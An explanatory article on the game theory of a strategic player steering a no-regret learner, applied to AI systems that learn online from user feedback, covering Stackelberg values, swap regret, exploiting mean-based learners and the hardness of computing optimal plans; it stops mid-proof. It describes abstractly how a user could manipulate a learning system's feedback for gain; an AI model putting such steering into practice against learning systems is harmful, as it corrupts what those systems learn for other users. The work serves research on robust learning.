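# Can a strategic user steer an AI system that learns online from feedback?

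## Repeated games, regret, and systems that learn from feedback

An AI system learns online when it keeps changing its behaviour during use, based on how people respond. Examples include a shopping site that reorders its pages according to what visitors click and a coding assistant whose developers keep retraining it on users' reactions. A strategic user chooses feedback to influence what the system will do later, whereas most people respond with only the current answer in mind.

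Game theory studies an abstract version of this situation with two players, a learner and an optimizer. The learner updates its behaviour from past payoffs by a fixed rule, and the optimizer anticipates those updates and plans a sequence of actions around them. In the AI case, the system is the learner and the strategic user is the optimizer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) started this line of work with a seller facing a buyer who bids using a learning algorithm. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended it to general two-player games.

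### What commitment is worth

A payoff table describes a two-player game. The optimizer picks a row, the learner picks a column, and each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Conitzer (2016) uses this game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* to show the advantage of moving first. Suppose for now that both players choose at the same time. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Up is the optimizer's best response to either column because its payoff is always 1 higher than Down's. If the learner expects Up, its best response is Left, which gives it 1, while Right gives it 0. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The optimizer gets 1.

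If the optimizer publicly and irrevocably commits to Down before the learner moves, the learner's best response is Right, and the optimizer earns 2. A promise alone would not work, because once the learner had settled on Right, the optimizer would earn 3 by switching to Up. A learner that foresaw the switch would stay with Left.

The optimizer can do better still with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Let $p$ be the probability of Up. Left then pays the learner $p$ on average and Right pays it $1-p$, so Right is a best response as long as $p$ is no more than one half. While the learner plays Right, the optimizer earns

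$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p,$$

which rises with $p$. At $p = 0.49$ the optimizer gets 2.49. At exactly one half the learner is indifferent between the columns, and if it breaks the tie in the optimizer's favour the optimizer gets 2.5. Beyond one half the learner moves to Left, and the optimizer's average drops to $p$, which is never more than 1.

The learner has to know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An optimizer that chose its row by tossing a fair coin and then announced the row would earn 1 after Up and 2 after Down, or 1.5 on average.

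The Stackelberg value, written $V$, is the most the optimizer can earn per round by publicly committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best responds. In symbols, with $u_O$ for the optimizer's payoff, $\alpha$ for its mixed strategy and $b$ for the learner's action,

$$V = \max_{\alpha,\,b}\; u_O(\alpha, b) \quad \text{where } b \text{ is a best response to } \alpha.$$

Because the maximum runs over $b$ as well as $\alpha$, the definition settles ties in the optimizer's favour. In this game $V = 2.5$, and the convention matters little because the optimizer can remove the tie by playing Up just under half the time, which barely lowers its payoff.

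### Regret and swap regret

Suppose the players repeat the game for $T$ rounds and add up their payoffs. The optimizer no longer needs a way to commit to a strategy, because the learner responds to past play and doesn't have to trust an announcement. If the optimizer plays Down slightly more than half the time, Right will have a higher payoff than Left over the past rounds, and a learner that follows its payoffs will gradually shift to Right.

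How reliably it drifts there depends on the learning rule, and the theory classifies rules by how well they do in hindsight. Write $a^t$ and $b^t$ for the actions of the optimizer and the learner in round $t$, and $u_L$ for the learner's payoff. The learner's regret, or external regret, is how much more it would have earned with the best single action, held fixed, against the same sequence:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( u_L(a^t, b) - u_L(a^t, b^t) \bigr).$$

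A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the other player does. If the learning rule is random, the condition applies to expected regret. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing largely fit this description.

The formula holds the optimizer's actions fixed, but an optimizer who plans ahead would often have acted differently if the learner had behaved differently. Low regret is therefore a weaker assurance against such a player than it sounds.

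Swap regret sets a harder standard. It is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with the best substitute for it. If $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a substitute to every action,

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( u_L(a^t, \pi(b^t)) - u_L(a^t, b^t) \bigr).$$

Swap regret is always at least as large as external regret, because external regret considers only the rules that replace every action with the same substitute. A separate example with three actions shows the difference. The table lists the payoff each action would have given in each of four rounds.

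| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mid | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that plays Left twice and then Right twice earns 2. Every fixed action would have earned 0 over the four rounds, so the learner's external regret is −2. But Mid would have earned 1 in each of the two rounds where the learner played Right. Replacing Right with Mid raises the total to 4, so the swap regret is 2. External regret misses this improvement because it compares the learner only with actions played in all four rounds, and the gains of Left and Mid in one half are cancelled by their losses in the other.

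### Multiplicative weights

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review by Hartline (2026), shows that every deterministic learning rule fails in the worst case. This includes the obvious rule, follow the leader, which plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. After $T$ rounds, the learner's total payoff is 0. At least one action went unplayed in at least half of those rounds, so playing it every time would have yielded a total of at least $T/2$.

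Multiplicative weights avoids the trap by choosing at random, with odds that lean towards whatever has paid well. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace the idea through machine learning, optimization and game theory, where researchers rediscovered it repeatedly. They state the rule for costs. Hartline's version, for payoffs between 0 and 1, is easier to run on the game above. Each action $b$ starts with weight 1, and after every round

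$$w_b^{t+1} = w_b^{t}\,(1+\varepsilon)^{u_L(a^t,\,b)}.$$

The learner plays each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The number $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an action's weight doubles whenever it would have paid 1 and stays put whenever it would have paid 0. Suppose the optimizer plays Down, Down, Up, Down:

| Round | Weights (Left, Right) | Chance of Right | Optimizer plays | Learner's expected payoff | Optimizer's expected payoff |
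|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | Down | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2/3 | Down | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 4/5 | Up | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 2/3 | Down | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Right would have earned the learner 3 over these rounds. Its expected total is about 2.03, which puts its regret at about 0.97.

The optimizer played Down in each of the first two rounds, although Up would have paid one point more. A player willing to give up payoff now for a better outcome later is non-myopic, and here the sacrifice shifted the learner towards Right. In round 3 the optimizer switched to Up while the learner was still responding to the earlier plays of Down. It earned 2.6 in that round, more than the Stackelberg value of 2.5. Playing Up also doubled the learner's weight on Left, so the chance of Right fell from 4/5 to 2/3.

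A learning rate of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too high for the no-regret guarantee. With $k$ actions and $T$ rounds, Hartline sets $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ and bounds the expected regret per round by $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. For two actions, this bound is about 0.17 over 100 rounds and 0.017 over 10,000. A low rate makes the learner less sensitive to noise but slower to pick up a good action.

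Multiplicative weights as described also requires the payoff of every action, including those the learner did not choose. Many real systems get feedback only on what they showed people. Theorists call this the bandit setting, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The EXP3 algorithm adapts multiplicative weights to this setting. It tries each action occasionally and divides each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action. For example, if EXP3 had a one-in-four chance of choosing an action and observes a payoff of 1, it records 4. It records 0 for every action it did not choose. On average, the recorded payoffs equal the true payoffs.

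### Learners that follow the running total

Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are both what Braverman and colleagues call mean-based learners. This property matters more for manipulation than the algorithms' regret bounds do. A mean-based learner almost always plays an action whose total past payoff is close to the highest. Formally, a learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever one action's total past payoff trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

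In the two-by-two game with $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the critical gap is 50 points. Suppose the optimizer has played Up 300 times and Down 100 times, giving Left a total of 300 and Right a total of 100. If the optimizer now plays Down in every round, Right immediately becomes the better action, but its total takes about 150 rounds to come within 50 points of Left's. Until then, the learner plays Right at most one time in twenty. The learner lags because it gives old payoffs as much weight as new ones. The lag doesn't help the optimizer in this game, since playing Down against Left gives it a payoff of zero. Deng and colleagues showed that the optimizer can benefit from the lag in some games where the learner has three actions.

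"Mean-based" describes how a learner chooses, and "no-regret" is a guarantee about how well it does. A learner can have either property without the other. Follow the leader is mean-based but can have very large regret, and some no-regret rules, including ones that keep swap regret low, are not mean-based.

### How AI systems adapt to their users

AI systems adapt to users in four main ways. Bandit algorithms, common in recommender systems, choose among a set of options, record the response and adjust. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fills seven slots on a retailer's product pages from eighteen candidates, counts a click as 1 and no click as 0, and retrains every day. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes another, in use at Spotify. Periodic preference tuning updates a language model to make responses like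 those rated well more likely and responses like those rated badly less likely. For example, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signal for an update in April 2025. In frequent reinforcement learning on live use, developers turn users' reactions into rewards and release new versions as often as every five hours, the pace that *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports for a coding model. In the fourth way, the system stores past exchanges, corrections or results and puts them into the model's context, the text it works from, on later tasks. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

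An AI system can also learn from feedback without changing its weights, by using past experience stored in its context or an external memory. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with frozen weights its own earlier attempts and their outcomes as context, and its average success across four sets of tasks rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. The feedback came from automatic graders. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent with an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, using verdicts and after-the-fact corrections from its ordinary work. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents keep their memories outside the weights, where developers can inspect and delete them more easily. Training still happens mostly offline, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language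 Models* (2026) observes, so user feedback typically doesn't change a model's weights between releases.

None of these systems exactly matches the learner in the theorems. The retailer's bandit comes close, with its short list of options and numerical rewards, but it trains on a moving window of recent days, so old clicks drop out. Its ranking rule is also deterministic, which exposes it to Hartline's worst-case argument, though ordinary shoppers are far from the worst case. A language model doesn't have a short list of actions with a running total for each, so whether it behaves like a mean-based learner has to be tested by experiment. The systems also differ in whose feedback counts. A bandit on a retail site pools feedback from all its visitors, while a memory can belong to a single user and change what the system does on the next task.

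### Steering and manipulation

Steering is any deliberate influence on which action the learner comes to play. Users can steer nearly any system that responds to feedback to some degree, and they don't need trickery to do it. For example, someone who marks down long answers and later gets shorter ones has steered the system, perhaps as its developers intended. How far one person can steer depends on practical matters such as how many other people's feedback goes into the same update.

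A learner can be easy to steer without being manipulable. It is manipulable if, in some game, a changing sequence of actions earns the optimizer more in the long run than the Stackelberg value, which is the most that a fixed mixed strategy can earn. In the two-by-two game, an optimizer that plays Down slightly more than half the time steers a no-regret learner to Right and averages close to 2.5. It can earn 2.6 in an occasional round, but no sequence keeps its average above 2.5, because, as Deng and colleagues proved, a no-regret learner with only two actions is never manipulable. Evidence that a user manipulated an AI system in this sense therefore has to show that varying the feedback over time got the user more than the best constant policy would have, not just that the feedback changed what the system did.

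## What the theorems say a forward-looking player can gain

### Selling to a buyer who learns

The first result of this kind concerned auctions. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item in each of $T$ rounds, and the buyer chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm. The item's value to the buyer varies from round to round, and the seller knows the probability of each value but never sees the actual one. The mathematics is the same if many buyers, each with a fixed value, arrive at random and the seller can't tell them apart. In the paper's running example, the item is worth 1/4 to half of the buyers, 1/2 to a quarter and 1 to the remaining quarter.

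A seller who posts one price and keeps it earns at most 1/4 per round, which is the seller's Stackelberg value. A price of 1/4 sells to everyone, a price of 1/2 to half the buyers, and a price of 1 to a quarter of them, so all three prices earn 1/4 per round.

A changing price does better. Suppose the seller accepts two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. The buyers are mean-based, so each keeps bidding 1 until that bid's cumulative payoff falls to zero. A buyer who values the item at 1/2 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, so the payoff reaches zero only at the end of the game. A buyer who values it at 1/4 gains 1/4 per round, then loses 3/4 per round, and stops bidding 1 two thirds of the way through.

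| Value to the buyer | Share of buyers | Buys until round | Average price paid per item | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2T/3 | 1/4 | T/12 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | T | 1/2 | T/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | T | 1/2 | T/8 |

Total revenue is $T/3$, a third more than the best fixed price earns. The first two groups pay, on average, exactly what the item is worth to them, although the seller never finds out who belongs to which group. Braverman and colleagues show that with more bids to choose from and careful timing, the seller can take almost the item's full value from every group, which comes to nearly $T/2$ in this example. The same schedule works whatever the mix of buyers.

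This scheme depends on buyers bidding more than the item is worth to them. A seller can still exploit buyers who would refuse to do that, by using prices that fall over time. In a second version of the example, a bid of 1/2 always buys the item for 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 buys nothing for the first third of the game and then buys the item for 1/4. Buyers who value the item at 1 keep paying 1/2 to the end, because bidding 1/2 has been profitable since the first round and the total profit from bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up until the last. The seller earns $7T/24$, or about $0.29T$.

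Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's schedule would find it obvious that these buyers should stop overpaying. A buyer who sees prices jump can't tell whether the jump is permanent or a temporary anomaly, so a rule that weighs all past rounds equally is a reasonable response.

### A floor against every no-regret learner

Deng and colleagues asked what an optimizer can earn in any two-player game. Their first theorem gives a lower bound. In a long enough game against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value $V$. It can do this by playing the same mixed strategy in every round, without knowing which learning rule the learner uses.

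The game from the previous section, with rows Up and Down and columns Left and Right, shows how the proof works. Its Stackelberg value is 2.5. Left and Right give the learner equal average payoffs when the optimizer plays Up with probability one half. To avoid this tie, the optimizer plays Up with probability 0.49, which makes the learner's average payoff per round 0.02 higher for Right than for Left.

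Each round the learner plays Left now adds 0.02 to its expected regret. If its total regret is at most $R$, it can play Left in at most $R/0.02$ rounds on average. For a no-regret learner, $R/T$ tends to zero, so the share of rounds spent on Left also tends to zero and the optimizer's average payoff tends to 2.49. If the optimizer chooses a probability closer to one half, the limit is closer to 2.5.

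For the general proof, let $\alpha$ be the optimizer's Stackelberg strategy and $b$ the learner's response to it. Suppose there is another strategy $\alpha'$ against which $b$ beats every other action by at least $\kappa$. The optimizer plays $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ and $\alpha'$ with probability $\delta$. Against this mixture, $b$ leads by at least $\delta\kappa$, so

$$\text{expected rounds in which the learner does not play } b \;\le\; \frac{R}{\delta\kappa}.$$

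Mixing in $\alpha'$ lowers the optimizer's payoff in proportion to $\delta$, so the optimizer can make the loss arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough $\delta$. In the example, $\alpha'$ is to play Down every time, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.02.

The proof fails if no such $\alpha'$ exists. Deng and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can play. This small game shows what can go wrong:

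| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the optimizer commits to Down, the learner gets 0 from either column. The Stackelberg value is defined with ties broken in the optimizer's favour, so $V = 1$. But Right is never worse than Left for the learner, so a learner that plays Right in every round has no regret whatever the optimizer does, and the optimizer gets nothing. The optimizer can't break the tie in favour of Left, because any use of Up makes Right strictly better.

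*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) uses a milder condition. Each action must either be the only best response to some mixed strategy or never be a best response. This excludes the troublesome ties but allows bad actions. The condition holds in almost all games, since small random changes to the payoffs almost always remove exact ties.

The learner can take a long time to settle. Against multiplicative weights, the regret bound from the previous section is about 167 points over 10,000 rounds. With a margin of 0.02, that bound allows the learner to play Left in more than 8,300 of those rounds, so the guarantee is weak. An optimizer that plays Up with probability 0.4 has a margin of 0.2, which limits Left to about 830 rounds and guarantees an average of about 2.23. The smaller margin gives a better guarantee only in much longer games. Over ten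 million rounds, it guarantees an average of about 2.44, compared with 2.39 for the larger margin.

### Where the floor is also the ceiling

In some games no sequence of actions earns more than $V$ per round in the long run. One such class is constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Take any sequence the optimizer might play, and let $\alpha$ be the mixed strategy with the same frequencies. The learner's best fixed action earns as much against the sequence as a best response earns against $\alpha$, and a no-regret learner falls short of this by at most $R$. Every point the learner gets is a point the optimizer doesn't get. So the optimizer earns at most what $\alpha$ would have earned against a best-responding learner, plus $R$, and its total can't exceed

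$$VT + R.$$

A small gain is still possible. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns. Suppose the kicker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, so $V$ is one half. If the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights, the kicker can gain by alternating left and right. Each kick to the left makes the goalkeeper slightly more likely to dive left, so the next kick, to the right, scores slightly more than half the time. That kick makes the goalkeeper's weights even again, and the cycle repeats. At the learning rate from the previous section, alternating brings about 10 extra goals in 10,000 kicks and about 100 in a million. The total gain grows with the square root of the number of kicks, so the gain per kick shrinks toward zero.

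Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, also give a strategy that earns more than the value of the one-shot game against a learner using multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, under certain conditions, gains on the same square-root scale are possible even when the learner's record of payoffs contains errors. But they also show that planning ahead adds little in zero-sum games: a player who just picks the best reply to the learner's current odds in each round comes within $R$ of the payoff from the best possible sequence.

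The ceiling also holds in every game where the learner has only two actions, say Left and Right. If Right would have done much better in the rounds where the learner played Left, then playing Right throughout would have beaten the learner's actual record by the same amount, since nothing changes in the rounds where it already played Right. The no-regret guarantee rules this out. So in the Left rounds, the optimizer's actions must have made Left close to a best response, and an optimizer can't average much more than $V$ against a best response. The same argument applies to the Right rounds.

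This argument in effect shows that, with two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret limits the optimizer to $V$ with any number of actions.

The theorem holds for each kind of buyer separately, so the auction with two bids is not a counterexample. If the seller could recognise the buyers who value the item at 1/2, it could charge them 1/2 every time, and the changing price earns no more than that from them. The seller gains because the same price schedule leads different buyers to pay different average prices, which a single fixed price can't do.

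### A game in which changing course pays

The argument fails with three actions. Replacing all the learner's actions with Mid changes both the rounds in which it played Left and those in which it played Right, and a large loss in one set can offset a large gain in the other. Deng and colleagues built a game that exploits this, with a small adjustable payoff set here to 0.1.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
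|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives the optimizer a payoff of 2. But Bottom also makes Mid attractive to the learner, and Mid gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If the optimizer uses a fixed mixed strategy that plays Top with probability $p$, the learner's average payoff is $1.1p - 1$ from Left, $1 - 2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right. Hartline sets out the possibilities as follows, here with the payoff of 0.1 filled in.

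| Probability of Top | Learner's best response | Optimizer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and 10/11 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is below 0 |
| More than 10/11 | Left | 0 |

At exactly one half, with the tie going to Right, the optimizer also gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, and the optimizer gains nothing in the long run from any fixed strategy.

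Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest running total. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Plays Left for 50 more rounds |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

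During the Top rounds, Left gains 0.1 per round and leads throughout. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so its lead of 50 is gone after 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is gaining 1 per round by then, but it starts from −500 and catches up only as the game ends.

The optimizer earns 0 in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450. Its total is 900, an average of 0.9 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. (The totals are tied before rounds 1 and 551. If both ties went against the optimizer, it would lose 4 points at most.)

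The learner gained 50 points from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds and earned 0 from Right, for a total of 0. The best fixed action would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret, the usual measure, is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in every round in which the learner played Right. This doesn't show up in external regret because Mid would have lost 500 points in the first half.

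The payoff of 0.1 keeps the learner on Left, which does the optimizer no harm, while Mid's total falls. If this payoff were zero, Left and Right would be tied during the Top rounds, and the optimizer would lose 2 in each round the learner played Right. A larger payoff would give Left a larger lead, which the optimizer would need more rounds to erase. With a payoff of $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.1, the plan averages $1 - \varepsilon$ per round against this learner.

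A learner that always follows the highest total is an idealization, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, including multiplicative weights and EXP3. As the learner follows the totals more closely, the bait in their game shrinks and the optimizer's average payoff tends to 1.

How quickly the gain appears depends on the learning rate. The plan averages about 0.26 over 1,000 rounds and about 0.80 over 100,000 against multiplicative weights at Hartline's rate, with the payoffs rescaled to fit the formula and the bait kept at 0.1. Most of the shortfall comes from the first half, when a slow learner still plays Right much of the time while the optimizer plays Top.

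Brown and colleagues calculated the highest payoff an optimizer could get against any no-regret learner. Over a whole game, each pair of actions occurs with some frequency. The no-regret condition requires only that the learner could not have done noticeably better by playing a single column throughout against the same rows. Finding the best frequencies for the optimizer under that condition is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the three-action game, the maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05, so the simple two-part plan comes fairly close.

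Brown and colleagues also show that for every game, a no-regret learner can be designed that lets the optimizer reach this maximum, but an ordinary mean-based learner may not. In some games, reaching the maximum requires the learner to play actions that are bad whatever the optimizer does. A mean-based learner almost never plays such actions, so in those games the optimizer can get no more than $V$ from it. How much the optimizer can gain against a mean-based learner therefore has to be checked for each game.

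### The running totals as a state

The plan above works because a mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as a position that the optimizer moves. Each row the optimizer plays moves the position in a fixed direction, given by the learner's payoffs in that row. The space of positions divides into regions, one for each of the learner's actions, where that action has the highest total. The optimizer's payoff in a round depends on the row it plays and the region the position is in.

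Finding the best sequence then becomes a control problem, like planning a route for a vehicle that earns different amounts in different areas. Only the differences between the totals matter, so a learner with three actions has a position with two coordinates. In the example these are Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right, and the route is

$$(0,0) \rightarrow (50,-500) \rightarrow (0,-450) \rightarrow (-450,0).$$

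While the learner plays Right, the optimizer gains 2 points for every point that Mid gains on Right, and loses 2 for every point that Mid falls back. So it can profit there only if Mid has already fallen behind while the learner was playing something else. If the optimizer played Top for more than half the game, Mid would fall too far behind to catch up in the remaining rounds, and if it played Top for less, Mid would take the lead before the end.

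The same map shows that the optimizer must lose points before it can repeat the plan. After round 1,000, another round of Bottom would put Mid in front, and the optimizer would start losing 2 points per round. If it goes back to Top instead, Left needs 4,500 rounds to recover from −450, and the learner plays Right throughout, so the optimizer loses 9,000 points. Those rounds also lower Mid by 4,500, so 4,500 rounds of Bottom would only recover the loss. To make a second profit, the optimizer has to keep playing Top after the learner has returned to Left. For example, 14,500 rounds of Top followed by 14,500 of Bottom earn a net 18,000 points, bringing its total to 18,900 over 30,000 rounds. If it had known the horizon from the start, it could have earned 27,000 by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second.

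Deng and colleagues prove that the best value in the control problem is, up to an arbitrarily small amount, the most an optimizer can guarantee against all mean-based learners with a schedule fixed in advance, without observing the learner. They also show that the optimizer can merge consecutive moves within one region into a single average move without changing the payoff, so a good plan needs to change course only at the borders between regions. Making every move twice as long doubles the total payoff, so only the moves' relative lengths matter. They conjecture that the best plan is either a route from the origin with no more moves than the learner has actions, or a loop under the same limit that the optimizer repeats at the same or a growing scale.

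*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies a principal who pays a learning agent according to results. In a "free-fall" plan, the principal offers one contract for a while and then pays nothing, profiting while the agent is slow to adjust. A plan of this kind is optimal if the principal can offer only a fixed share of the proceeds. With more flexible contracts, other plans can do better. In one example, the best free-fall plan earns at most 0.753 per round, while another plan earns at least 0.764. For games in general, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no efficient method can always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP.

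### What the proofs assume

The optimizer in these proofs knows the learner's payoffs. Without knowing them, it can't tell which mixed strategy to settle on or when the learner will switch actions. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that look identical to the optimizer and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimizer uses to find out which game it is in, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. So an optimizer that knows only that the learner has no regret can't be sure of getting even the minimum that Deng and colleagues established.

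The proofs also concern very long games, and the ceilings in particular can mislead over shorter ones. Hartline gives a game with two actions for the learner to illustrate how slowly a ceiling can take effect:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Its Stackelberg value is 0, since any use of Up makes Right the learner's best response. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the learner loses so little by playing Left that it is slow to stop. An optimizer that plays Up in every round against multiplicative weights, with the learning rate from the previous section, averages about 0.40 over 10,000 rounds and still about 0.08 over a million. This optimizer isn't manipulating the learner in the strict sense, since it never changes its action. Still, a user who cares about the next 10,000 interactions can gain before the learner corrects itself, so the eventual correction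 is little comfort to the learner's designers.

Not knowing how many rounds the game will last hurts the optimizer. The plan in the three-action game earns points only in its second half, so an optimizer that expected 1,000 rounds and got 500 would earn nothing. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the same uncertainty can reduce the principal's advantage in the contracting problem. All the totals in these theorems count a point in the last round the same as a point in the first, which suits a patient optimizer better than an impatient one.

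A single optimizer chooses every row in the theorems, whereas many AI systems pool feedback from large numbers of people. Suppose that in the three-action game the optimizer chooses the row in 10% of the rounds, and other people choose it in the rest by tossing a fair coin. Each of their rounds lowers Left's total by 0.45 on average, and the optimizer's plays of Top, which add only 0.1 each, can't make up for it, so Left's total never becomes the highest. Over a long game the learner plays Right almost throughout, so the optimizer loses 2 in each of its Top rounds, gains 2 in each of its Bottom rounds and breaks even. To keep Left's total the highest during the first half, it would need to control more than nine elevenths of the rounds, or about 82%. That threshold is specific to this game and to other people choosing at random, but the plan does depend on the optimizer choosing most of the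 rows the learner sees.

The floor also assumes a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that it can fail with two. In the first counterexample, the learners do equally well by coordinating on either of two pairs of actions, one of which gives the optimizer a payoff of 1 and the other 0. They play the second pair from the start and have no regret, because neither could gain by switching alone. In another counterexample, they cycle through three pairs, and the optimizer averages −1/3 even though its Stackelberg value is 0 when all ties go against it. D'Andrea proves that a lower floor still holds if the learners satisfy a stricter condition akin to low swap regret. That floor allows for correlation between the learners' actions, which can arise without communication because each learns from the other's past play.

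## What the manipulator must know and compute

The optimizer in the three-action game knew the learner's payoffs, its updating rule and the length of the game, and it faced only one learner. An optimizer with these advantages must still compute what sequence of actions to play, and that can be infeasible in large games.

### Searching for the best sequence

The optimizer's best sequence of moves is easy to compute in a small game. A learner using multiplicative weights responds to its running totals, which depend on how often the optimizer has played each row but not on the order. With two rows and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 possible combinations of counts, and a computer can work backwards from the last round to find the best move for each one. With 20 rows, there are more than $10^{41}$ combinations.

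Three papers show that no efficient shortcut exists for games in general, provided that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game and the number of rounds. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently.

Assos and colleagues gave the first of these proofs in 2024, for a learner that uses fictitious play, another name for follow the leader. They used the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. No efficient method for it exists unless P = NP. They turned any network into a game in which the optimizer can earn $T$ points if the round trip exists and at most $T-1$ if it doesn't. A method that always found the best sequence would therefore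 solve the network problem.

A loss of one point in $T$ is very small. The 2024 paper left open whether an efficient method could come close enough to the best total that the loss per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. Also, fictitious play is not a no-regret rule.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) addresses both limits. It proves that against multiplicative weights, every efficient method falls short of the best total by at least $cT$ in some games, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. The result holds even at a learning rate of $1/T^{0.99}$, at which the learner changes very slowly. The number of actions must still grow with $T$, but it can grow as slowly as any fixed power of $T$.

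The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which each leg between two cities has a weight of 1 or 2 and the goal is to find the heaviest tour. The optimizer's actions are the legs, and it does best by following a tour, playing each leg for many rounds in a row. The total payoffs of some of the learner's actions depend on how often the optimizer enters and leaves each city. If the optimizer overuses a city, one of these actions comes to have the highest total payoff, and the optimizer earns almost nothing for the rest of the game. The optimizer's total payoff is therefore roughly proportional to the weight of a tour, so a nearly optimal tour could be derived from a nearly optimal plan.

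The loss grows in proportion to $T$, but the constant of proportionality is tiny. The main construction rules out efficient methods that always earn at least 1069/1070 (about 99.907%) of the best total. An efficient method that always earned 99.9% would be consistent with the theorem.

### Activate, then harvest

In 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. They also let the optimizer play a mixed strategy in every round. This might have made the problem easier, because mixing makes a one-shot commitment easy to compute.

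The proof starts from a network of $N$ points, some joined by links. An independent set is a group of points with no links between them. No efficient method can even distinguish a network with a large independent set from one whose largest independent set is 128 times smaller, unless P = NP.

In the game built from this network, the learner has one action for each point, a neutral action whose reward is always 0, and a set of "alarm" actions. The optimizer can activate a point, harvest a point or play a setup action. It gets a reward, of 1, only when it harvests a point while the learner is playing that point's action. Activating a point raises the total for that point's action, and harvesting the point lowers it again.

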